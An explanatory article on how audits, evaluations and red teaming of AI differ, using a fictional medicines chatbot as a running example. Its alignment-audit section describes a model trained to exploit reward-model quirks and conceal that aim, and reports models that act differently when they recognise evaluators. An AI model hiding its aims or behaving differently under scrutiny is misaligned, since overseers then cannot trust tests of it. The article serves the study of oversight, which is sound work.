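# What "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" mean in AI, and what happens when the meanings differ

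## Who uses these words, and what every check consists of

In artificial intelligence (AI), "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" refer to ways of examining a model, a product that contains one, or the company behind it. Roughly, an auditor compares evidence with a requirement and reaches a conclusion that other people may rely on. An evaluation measures or describes something, with or without a pass mark. A red team looks for failures as an adversary would. Audit came to AI from fields such as accounting, and red teaming from security. Companies, customers and governments now use all three terms about the same products, but people from different professions take them to mean different kinds of work.

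Dosewell is a fictional chat assistant that a software company sells to hospitals to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The company licenses a large language model (a network that has learned from text how to produce text) from another developer, then adds a drug database, filters to block dangerous answers, and a chat window. Its brochure describes Dosewell as "audited, evaluated and red-teamed". A hospital's head pharmacist would learn very little from this description, even if it were true.

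### Four readers of one brochure

An accountant who read "audited" would ask who signed the conclusion and for whom, because an accountant needs a check to produce an opinion that people outside the work can rely on. In accounting, "audit" refers primarily to financial statements. For other subjects, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international rules, uses the term "assurance engagement". IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines this as work in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, which must raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject. Consulting does not count, so a firm that spent a month advising Dosewell's maker on safety has given no assurance, however good the advice. The users can be inside the company, though. *The five elements*, a guide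 from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, includes a board that wants a conclusion about its own management.

Security engineers expect a check to produce a list of defects to fix. To them, "red-teamed" suggests an authorised attack. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. The group's purpose is to improve those defences by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. So a security engineer wants to know what the attackers got into and whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses they used. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a branch of the older security practice. It credits security teams with a strong habit of reporting weaknesses so that the people responsible will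 act, but finds that AI red teams often have no explicit arrangements for holding anyone to account.

Machine learning researchers need a measurement that they can publish and others can compare with their own, so they look for a number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "AI evaluation" for any systematic assessment of a system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or real-world effects, but notes that some people use it only for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The short form, "evals", varies in meaning between organisations. Researchers may also expect a number when a system is described as "red-teamed", because much red teaming is now automated. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes automated methods that make red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking.

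A regulator has a duty to enforce the law, so it reads the brochure to check whether the company did what the law requires. The answer depends on what the law's words cover. The *Glossary of Terms* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, which would include a good deal of what the accountant rejects. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, warns regulators that a testing requirement will be wide open to interpretation if it treats red teaming as a synonym for AI testing and offers no common definition. Dosewell's maker could comply with such a requirement by doing an afternoon's work.

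### Seven parts

Whatever its name, a check has an object, which is the model, system or organisation being examined. It may also have a criterion, which is the requirement or threshold for judging the object. An examiner with a certain level of access follows a method and produces an output, such as a score, a list of faults or a signed opinion. The consequence is what anyone must or may do because of that output.

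*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields along similar lines, using five features: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (including access), professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. It found wide differences between schemes that are all called audits, which is a good reason to ask what a check consists of before arguing over its name.

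Here is one way in which Dosewell's brochure could be true.

| | "Audited" | "Evaluated" | "Red-teamed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's handling of complaints | The licensed language model alone | The finished assistant |
| Criterion | The company's own safety policy | None | A list of answers Dosewell must never give |
| Examiner | A consultancy that the company hired | The model's developer | Five security contractors |
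| Access | Records and staff interviews | The model, without filters or database | An ordinary patient's account |
| Method | Comparing a sample of records with the policy | 1,000 fixed pharmacy exam questions | Two weeks of attempts to get past the filters |
| Output | A signed conclusion that the company follows its policy | 91% correct | A list of 14 faults |
| Consequence | The company may quote the conclusion | None | The company fixes 11 faults before launch |

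Nobody in the table measured how often the finished assistant gives an ordinary patient a wrong answer, which is probably what the pharmacist most wants to know. The red team tested the finished assistant, but it looked for the worst answers. It found fourteen faults in two weeks of deliberate attack, which can't be used to estimate how common bad answers are in normal use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that red teaming is adversarial and does not represent a population of users. The brochure also omits the three faults that remain.

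### Model, system, organisation

The 91% applies to the model, which is the trained network on its own. Patients will use the system, which is that network plus the database, the filters and the chat window. The system may do better than the model because the database supplies a correct dose where the model would have guessed, or worse because an overcautious filter blocks a correct and harmless answer.

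*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one part. It proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, and argues that auditors should look at the whole organisation because risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together. A company can also do harm with a model it never releases, for instance by using it internally, and a test of public products would miss that. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil rights group that works on technology policy, takes a similar view but focuses on the people affected. It argues that measurements of a model are often only weakly related to what happens once people use it.

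Tests of models are still useful. A researcher comparing two models has good reason to exclude everything else. But the score can mislead when a brochure uses it to advertise something other than the model tested.

### Measuring and judging

A score of 91% means 90 wrong answers on the exam's 1,000 questions. If the finished assistant erred at the same rate and patients asked it 400 questions a day, it would give 36 wrong answers daily. Whether a hospital can accept that depends on which answers are wrong and what the alternative is, and the score shows neither. To turn the measurement into a judgement, someone has to supply a criterion, such as no more than one error per thousand answers about dosage.

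*Conformity assessment* (2020), the standards bodies ISO and IEC's common vocabulary for this kind of work, separates the two steps. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. An audit means obtaining information about the object and evaluating it objectively to find how far it meets specified requirements, which somebody must define before the audit begins. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) likewise holds that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act. Bogen's report recommends that evaluators also set the range of acceptable results before they run the test. Otherwise, a developer who already knows the the score is 91% can choose 90% as the pass mark.

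"Evaluation" can cover judging as well as measuring, so its meaning overlaps with that of "audit". Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, and they make evaluation against standards one half of an audit. "Benchmark" also has more than one meaning. IAASB uses the word to define criteria, so an accountant's benchmark is the standard for a judgement, while a machine learning researcher's benchmark is a test that may have no pass mark.

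### First, second and third party

The examiner's label causes more trouble than any other part of a check, because two systems use "first party", "second party" and "third party" differently. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the first party provides the object being examined or is that object. The second party has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A consultant working on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party.

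Writers on AI audits mostly classify them by the auditor's contractual relationship to the audited organisation. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of people and organisations in the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) say that a company's own teams conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the company being audited conduct third-party audits. On the same basis, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the "big four" accountancy firms as second-party auditors when a developer hires them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) prefers to call a hired independent firm "external" and keeps "third-party" for examiners the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators and journalists.

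The consultancy in Dosewell's table is a second party by the contract rule. By ISO/IEC's rule, it is a third party if it is free of the company's control and a first party if it is not. Even two papers that Raji co-wrote in the same year, *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Outsider Oversight*, differ on this. *Outsider Oversight* describes third-party auditors as ostensibly independent parties engaged to do an audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. It adds that oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as an audit, and warns that the terms are unstable.

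Companies have an interest in using the most flattering label. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the example of pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors for the company, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. A milder disagreement over labels arises under European law. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to commission and pay for audits by independent organisations, and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classes these audits as second-party.

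ISO/IEC's definition is better because it classifies examiners by whose interest they serve and separates the developer from the buyer. It does not cover who paid for the check, so a careful description should include that too. A check is not always better when the examiner is further removed from the company. Investigative journalists at ProPublica, who had no contract to protect, showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But such outsiders often cannot see the code, training data or internal records available to a company's own staff.

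### A complaint about loose words

In *Assessing AI*, a January 2025 report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen argues that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and that this ambiguity creates mismatched expectations and threatens to impair efforts to put policy into practice. The report therefore sorts assessments by breadth and independence instead of by name. In the 2025 talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen warned that lawmakers who are unclear about what they want may pass laws that appear to meet their goals but miss them, and that companies can then comply on paper by pointing to some red teaming or some audit. Two people may agree that auditing matters and only later discover that one meant the most advanced models and the other meant classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories.

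Red teaming is Bogen's clearest example. Some people use the term to mean an open-ended search for unforeseen harms, which calls for a wide range of testers who are free to test as they choose. Others mean a test of a particular safeguard, which may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. Either would satisfy a law that requires "red teaming" without specifying which kind.

It seems clear that people use these words loosely. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* reports that many use "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing to find out what a system can do. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* finds that "audit" is used for many different kinds of evaluation.

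The claim about laws is a prediction, and Bogen's legal examples do not fit it very well. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit and names the measure of bias to use. Bogen objects that such a narrow measure is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. That is a fault in the criterion, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the meaning of "audit". Bogen also observes that European platform audits will struggle to bring about the right changes without concrete expectations of how platforms should handle specific risks, so the problem there is a missing criterion. Loose wording would be the cause if legislators wanted one kind of check and the text let companies supply another. Weak enforcement, too few competent examiners or a badly chosen metric can produce the same disappointing result under a law whose terms are clear.

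## What an audit is to accountants, standards bodies, engineers and AI researchers

At least five kinds of work on AI are called audits. Accountants give an opinion on a claim a company has made. Certification bodies check whether a company runs itself as a standard requires, and software engineers compare a program, or the process behind it, with its specification. Journalists and academics test other people's systems for unequal or harmful results. Machine learning researchers search a model for aims its developer did not intend. Dosewell, the fictional medicines assistant, could go through all five audits in a year and get five different verdicts, because each auditor would ask a different question.

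### An accountant's opinion on a claim

Suppose Dosewell's maker announces that in 2026 it answered 95% of patients' complaints within two working days, and asks an accountancy firm for an opinion on that claim. Under IAASB rules, the firm must first decide whether the job can produce an opinion. It needs a subject, here the handling of complaints, and criteria for measuring it, such as what counts as a complaint, when the two days start, and whether an automatic reply counts as an answer. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's users must be able to see them. The firm must also be independent and expect to get the evidence it needs. If the company restricts the work so much that the firm expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the firm must normally refuse to accept it as an assurance engagement.

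These conditions are hard to meet in AI, because much of what people want an auditor to confirm has no agreed criteria. If the company asked for an opinion that Dosewell is "safe", the accountant would have to decline until someone defined safety in terms that two competent people could apply with similar results.

The strength of the conclusion also needs settling. For reasonable assurance, the firm must reduce the risk of endorsing a materially false claim (one wrong enough to affect its users' decisions) to an acceptably low level. It would work out how the 95% figure might be wrong, study the company's controls over the complaints log, test those controls if it meant to rely on them, and trace a sample of complaints back to the patients' original messages. For limited assurance, the firm accepts a higher risk and does less. It might interview the complaints manager, compare the monthly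 figures and look closely only at months that seem odd. If it finds signs of a material error, it must investigate further until it can tell whether there is one.

The two levels are worded differently in the report. ICAEW explains that reasonable assurance is worded positively, with the firm saying that in its opinion the company's figure is correct in all material respects. Limited assurance is worded negatively, with the firm saying that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. The two are easy to confuse when reading quickly. IAASB asks only that limited assurance raise users' confidence by a clearly more than trivial amount, and it attaches no percentage to either level, so the amount of work behind limited assurance can vary considerably.

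Accountants also sell a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which the client chooses the checks and the firm reports the result of each without drawing an overall conclusion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) does not count this as assurance. By contrast, SOC 2 reports, which many buyers ask software suppliers for, contain an accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls.

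An accountant's opinion most often misleads when readers take it to cover more than it does. The firm may confirm the 95% figure exactly while Dosewell tells patients to take the wrong dose, because the figure covers only how promptly complaints are answered, not the accuracy of the answers that caused them. Competence is also a problem. The IAASB lets the firm use an outside expert, but the partner who signs must know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, and few accountants know that much about language models.

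### A certifier's audit of a management system

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), also known as ISO 19011, give the standards bodies' account of how to audit one. The auditor compares evidence, such as records, statements and other verifiable information, with requirements, which can come from a standard, a law, a contract or the organisation's own policies. Each comparison yields a finding of conformity or nonconformity (an unmet requirement), and the auditor draws an overall conclusion from the findings. The fourth edition came out in May 2026, and the main changes ISO lists concern remote auditing.

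For AI, the requirements usually come from ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organisation establishes, runs and keeps improving a management system for the AI it provides or uses. According to DQS, a firm that sells this certification, the certifier carries out a two-stage audit, issues a certificate if the company conforms, and returns periodically for surveillance. If Dosewell's maker wanted a certificate, an auditor might find that the company requires a recorded test after every change to its drug database, ask for a sample of changes, and look for the matching test records. Each missing record would be evidence of a nonconformity.

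How much confidence the sample deserves depends partly on its size. Suppose the company makes thousands of changes a year and skipped the test for 2% of them. An auditor who picks 30 changes at random has a 55% chance of finding no skipped tests (0.98 to the 30th power). With 150 changes, that chance falls to about 5%. ISO explained in the 2018 edition of its guidelines that auditors generally have to work from samples because their time and resources are limited, and that the quality of the sampling affects how far anyone can trust the conclusion.

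ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for AI to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, the knowledge that auditors must have, sampling across several sites, surveillance visits and the suspension of certificates. A compulsory annex explains how to work out how long an audit should take. Without such a rule, a certifier could undercut its competitors by spending too little time on each audit.

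None of this work requires the auditor to find out how often Dosewell is wrong. Suppose the company's procedure requires its head of safety to review the test results and record a decision before each release. The tests show errors in 8% of answers about dosage. The head of safety writes down a reason for going ahead, signs the form and files it. A good auditor might ask whether that decision fits the company's own risk policy, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for a medicines assistant, so the company could conform fully to the standard and still have a bad product.

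*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the European Union's AI Act needs standards aimed at the risks that products pose to individuals. The law firm Freshfields similarly contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard on governance inside an organisation, with the Act, a binding law on product safety. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the whole company, because the "organisation" can be a single department, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes.

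Certification can still be useful to a buyer, because a supplier that tests every change and investigates complaints is more likely to notice a fault than one that does neither. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". The danger is that a company preparing for its certifier does only that, and gets good at producing records while the product stays the same.

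### A software engineer's audit

Software engineers had a formal definition of "audit" long before chatbots existed. IEEE 1028, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, separates audits from four kinds of review: management reviews, technical reviews, inspections and walk-throughs. Colleagues inspect code to find defects, whereas in an audit a third party independently examines whether a software product or process complies with specifications, standards, contracts or other criteria.

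The person who commissions the audit sets its purpose, scope and criteria. The auditors then read documents, interview staff and examine the product, and report their observations as major or minor. The organisation is responsible for fixing any problems, so that the auditors do not judge their own repairs.

With this kind of audit, a hospital could get firm answers about parts of Dosewell. Its contract might require the assistant to record every answer it gives, along with the version of the drug database it consulted. An auditor can examine the code, trigger some answers and check whether they are recorded. A specification for the answers themselves is much harder to write, because patients can ask anything and there are many acceptable ways to reply. If the specification is poor or incomplete, software that meets it will still pass the audit.

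A system can also fail when each part meets its own specification. If the database starts giving doses in milligrams per millilitre while the rest of Dosewell still expects milligrams per tablet, both components may work as designed and the patient still gets the wrong dose. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to failures of integration. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots had not been trained to counter the errors that followed.

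Davis and colleagues describe aerospace audits of integration as meeting three conditions. The auditors are independent and external. They follow a systematic, traceable process set by a standard or certification scheme. They gather evidence at the level where a fault would occur, so a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft.

### An audit from outside

Accountants, certifiers and software auditors all work with the cooperation of the organisation they examine. External audits of algorithms are often done without it. The auditor is typically a journalist, an academic or a campaign group checking whether a system treats some people worse than others or causes other harm.

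In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) lists the usual methods. Auditors can feed a system chosen inputs and look for patterns in the outputs, set up fake accounts that behave like users, or ask real users to donate records of what a platform showed them. Donated records are more realistic than fake accounts because they come from people using the system for their own purposes. Auditors can use all these methods without seeing the code, but if they see only inputs and outputs, they will have trouble explaining why a system behaves as it does.

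The best-known example is *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 study of the reoffending score COMPAS, which American courts used. Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, then checked who faced new charges over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

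The company behind the score, then called Northpointe, rejected the conclusion, arguing that Black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at similar rates. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in the first and 300 in the second. A test flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 70% of those flagged in each group reoffend. By Northpointe's measure, the test is fair. But it has wrongly flagged 150 of the 500 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (30%), compared with 90 of 700 in the second (13%). When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect test generally can't equalise both measures.

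ProPublica's figures showed a large difference in error rates, which outsiders could check because the journalists published their data and method. Whether that difference makes the score unfair depends on the criterion for fairness. The courts had not set one, and the two sides used different ones. The owner of a system can often reply to an outside audit that it used the wrong criterion, and has a strong incentive to do so.

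### A search for hidden aims

Training rewards a language model for producing some outputs over others, and it can give the model an aim that its developer did not intend and that ordinary use does not reveal. Researchers call the search for such aims an alignment audit. Their methods are hard to judge because when a team finds nothing, it may have searched badly or there may have been nothing to find.

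In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic got round this problem by giving a model a hidden objective themselves. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained the model to please reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human judgement during training. They first gave it documents describing about fifty supposed quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the quirks, but held a few back. The model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a set of separate habits. Further training taught it to conceal that aim when questioned.

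Four teams that knew nothing about the aim or how the researchers had produced it had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. Three teams could examine its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and its training data. All three found the aim, using searches of the data, unusual prompts, and interpretability tools that pick out meaningful patterns inside the network. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim.

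The experiment gives good evidence that an alignment audit can work, and some evidence that access matters. But only one team had less access, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that of the team's skill, or the value of the weights from that of the data. The training data also contained evidence of the planted aim, in documents about the quirks that the model exploited. An aim that arose by accident might not leave such useful evidence.

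Anthropic's researchers next tried to automate the work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported that an AI investigator identified the planted aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. Later that year, the company released Petri, a free tool in which one model tests another in invented conversations and a third scores the transcripts. Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, and its scores look more like the results of an evaluation than an auditor's explanation of a model's aims.

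The behaviour these audits rely on has become harder to interpret. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the test, which varied the user's apparent identity and kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the models gave employees of AI companies more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced, because auditors cannot anticipate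 new problems from random samples of past conversations.

### What 58 documents can tell us

Davis and colleagues' paper is also a scoping review, a survey of what has been written on a subject. They collected 4,259 documents, mostly by searching six databases in November 2024, and kept the 58 about auditing how an AI system's parts work together, how the system fits its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact. Their percentages therefore describe audits of these kinds of integration, and would be a poor guide to audits of a model on its own or to AI auditing as a whole.

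Within that area, the review found little agreement. The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, from technical performance to trust, with an average of seven qualities per document. Thirty-eight of the documents (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit rather than apply an existing method. Over half name no explicit auditor role. Where documents do describe who takes part, the work is often shared. The system's users take a leading role in about 40% of them, and its developers are involved in nearly half.

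Davis and colleagues compared this literature with the three conditions from aerospace. Most of the audits had no independent external auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. More of the audits met the condition about testing at the right level, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected documents that looked beyond the model. Even so, some work that claimed to audit whole systems for classifying melanoma measured only the model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

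That is a fair conclusion about what people publish. A literature review can show which ideas are in circulation and how authors use their words, but not how many companies commission audits, how well auditors do them, or whether anyone acts on the findings. Companies rarely publish internal audits, and academic journals are more likely to publish a new framework than another application of an old one, so proposals are probably over-represented. A paper that names no auditor may describe work in which everybody involved knew who was in charge. The reviewers also left out ISO and IEEE standards, the documents most likely to spell out an auditor's duties, and their search predates both Anthropic's experiment and ISO/IEC 42006. Finding out about practice would require interviewing auditors and reading their reports. Davis and colleagues themselves recommend studying practitioners at work.

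### Five kinds of audit compared

| Kind of audit | Criterion | Evidence | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's assurance engagement | Rules for measuring a claim, fixed at the start and visible to users | Records, tests of controls, interviews | A written opinion, at reasonable or limited assurance | Readers apply an opinion on one claim to the whole product |
| Management-system audit | Requirements of a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, and the organisation's own rules | Samples of records, interviews, observation | Findings, nonconformities and often a certificate | Good paperwork around a bad product |
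| Software audit | Specification, standard or contract | Code, documents, the running product | Major and minor observations | The specification leaves out what matters |
| Outside algorithm audit | A norm that the auditor chooses, such as equal error rates | Inputs and outputs, public records, users' data | A published finding | The owner disputes the norm or the method |
| Alignment audit | No aims that the developer did not intend | Conversations, training data, the network's internals | An account of what the model is after | The search misses the aim, or the model behaves differently under test |

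### Whether the criterion must come first

IAASB and ISO include a criterion in their definitions, and Verma and colleagues describe an audit as typically a check against predefined standards. Diakopoulos quotes a broader definition from a 2026 MIT Press book, in which an audit can examine the "core claims, expectations, or standards" attached to an AI system, and adds that the auditor's expectations may come from ethical principles or wider social norms. On that view, ProPublica plainly conducted an audit, even though no authority had told Northpointe which error rates to equalise.

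Setting the criterion before the audit keeps a company from choosing a pass mark to suit its score, and keeps a hostile auditor from trying twenty measures and publishing the worst result. It also makes a clean result informative. If an auditor checks for one stated fault by a stated method and does not find it, a reader can work out roughly what has been ruled out, as with the sample of 150 changes.

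But auditors who work from a fixed list can only find the faults that somebody thought to put on it. If Anthropic's four teams had received a checklist of known bad behaviours, adding chocolate to recipes would not have been on it. Outside auditors also object that the people with the power to set criteria are often the ones whose systems need examining.

Treating the search and the verdict as separate steps resolves much of this disagreement. Auditors can look for anything they like, provided they define failure before they declare that a system has passed or failed. Some outside audits already do this. For example, Radiya-Dixit and Neff, whose work Davis and colleagues include, drew up a scorecard and applied it to facial recognition trials by three British police forces. An open-ended search is still valuable if it finds a hidden aim, but finding nothing doesn't show that a model "passed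 its audit", because nobody defined passing.

### Whether the auditor must be independent

Every standards body's definition of an audit mentions independence, but the requirements differ. The IAASB makes it a condition of taking the job. ISO accepts internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself. The 2018 edition of its standard asked auditors to be independent of the activity they examine wherever practicable, but conceded that this may be impossible in a small organisation. Verma and colleagues define an audit as independent, but also describe internal audits by a company's own staff. They say outsiders do not find these audits credible, partly because companies seldom share the results.

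Diakopoulos would judge an internal audit by the power and independence of the unit that does it. If the product team checks its own work, he suggests calling the check an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise. Accountants would object to "assurance", which they reserve for work by someone independent.

Independent auditors tend to have less access to the systems they audit. Nearly three quarters of the audits in Davis and colleagues' review take an internal approach, and they think this may be because insiders hold the data and the permissions. Anthropic's experiment suggests how much access can matter. Its teams were blind, meaning that they did not know the answer. Blinding is a separate safeguard from having no stake in the answer, because it protects an experiment from the auditors' expectations but not from pressure by an employer who dislikes the finding.

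Davis and colleagues point to an international audit programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems under audit, and they see no reason why trade secrets should excuse AI companies from the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Krywko found critics who expected this to erode the evaluators' independence. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and become reluctant to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

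Their other worry was about editing. Anthropic would keep the right to remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about removals to be political and commercial. Friendships may well soften a report, but readers can at least judge its tone. A deleted passage is harder to allow for, so it would help if someone other than the company had the final say over deletions.

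## What evaluation, testing, verification and validation establish

Auditors must give their clients a conclusion, but many AI evaluations end with a number. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as the de facto method of evaluating AI, and the 91% behind Dosewell's claim to be "evaluated" is a benchmark score. Engineers who evaluate, test, verify and validate firewalls, control software and medical devices start from a stated requirement or use, so they often reach conclusions that a score can't support.

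### How 1,000 questions become 91%

The developer of Dosewell's language model had to make many choices to arrive at that figure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to such choices for outside evaluators, written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

Evaluators begin by deciding why they want a measurement and what they mean to measure, which the network calls the construct. A pharmacy exam measures knowledge of medicines. The ability to advise a worried patient who has left out relevant facts is a different construct, and a model could have one without the other. Evaluators should also read the questions. If the questions are too easy, every good model will score close to 100% and the test won't separate them. If the questions were in a model's training data,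 the model may simply remember the answers.

The evaluator then chooses the prompt and settings, including whether the model answers with a letter from A to D or in writing, and how much it reasons first. Adjusting these to bring out what a model can do is called capability elicitation. The adjustments must be made on questions separate from the exam's, because a prompt tuned on the exam will fit that exam's quirks. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. It considers mixing these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

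The answers then have to be marked. A short program can mark multiple choice. For written answers, evaluators often use a second language model with a marking scheme, and the network advises comparing that model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. If the model being tested attempts each question several times, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the attempts. Suppose it has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly, and tries each one five times. Its average score will be about 60%, which is also the chance that a patient who asks once gets a correct answer. If the evaluator counts a question as correct when at least three of the five attempts are correct, the score will be about 68%. If one correct attempt is enough, it will be about 99%.

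Evaluators should read some of the transcripts before reporting anything, because an average score doesn't show why a model did well or badly. The model may have known the answer but put it in the wrong format, or refused a harmless question. It may have cheated, for instance by finding the answers online. The company hosting the model may also have served a degraded version of it.

The last step is to work out how far the score applies beyond the exam. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If the 1,000 pharmacy questions are a random sample of such a population, a score of 91% gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89.2% to 92.8%, so generalised accuracy could be below a pass mark of 90%. With only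 250 questions left after tuning, the interval would be about twice as wide.

Two equal scores can also come from different patterns of error. NIST found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models performed more consistently when the same question was repeated, but their performance varied more from question to question. If Dosewell's errors recurred on the same questions, they would be easier to find and fix than inconsistent errors, with which a patient who asked twice might get two different doses.

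### What a model can do, tends to do and is kept from doing

An evaluator might test capability by checking whether Dosewell's model can work out which medicines are dangerous together. To test tendency, which researchers also call propensity, the evaluator might check whether Dosewell guesses a dose when its database has no entry, instead of sending the patient to a pharmacist. To test safeguards, the evaluator might check whether the filters block someone who is trying to get instructions for misusing a drug.

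The International Network treats measuring capability, tendency and safeguards as separate evaluations, and its guide mostly covers capability. Evaluators measuring capability look for prompts that work well and may switch the safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Those measuring tendency need prompts like those of ordinary patients, since coaxing would change the behaviour they want to observe. Those measuring safeguards leave the protections on and try to defeat them, and often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

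Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions about dangerous combinations correctly with the filters off. With the filters on, it refuses 60 and gets 32 of the other 40 right. A score of 32% describes the protected product fairly well, but it greatly understates what the model can answer, and so what a user could learn by getting past the filters. The network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and document any attempt to bypass them. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the score describes the protected product or the model without its filters.

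Tendency is probably the hardest of the three to measure because models may behave differently when tested, a problem alignment auditors also face. A test still gives useful evidence of what a model can do when the model knows it is being tested, but weaker evidence of how it usually behaves, just as people may act differently when they know someone is watching. CSET reports that the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models nevertheless requires developers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities.

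### Security, quality and fitness for a purpose

The firewall on the hospital's network may have a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. To get one, its maker writes a security target, which identifies the product and version to be evaluated, the threats it should resist, the functions that resist them, and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as that its administrators are trustworthy. A laboratory then examines the product against the security target, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

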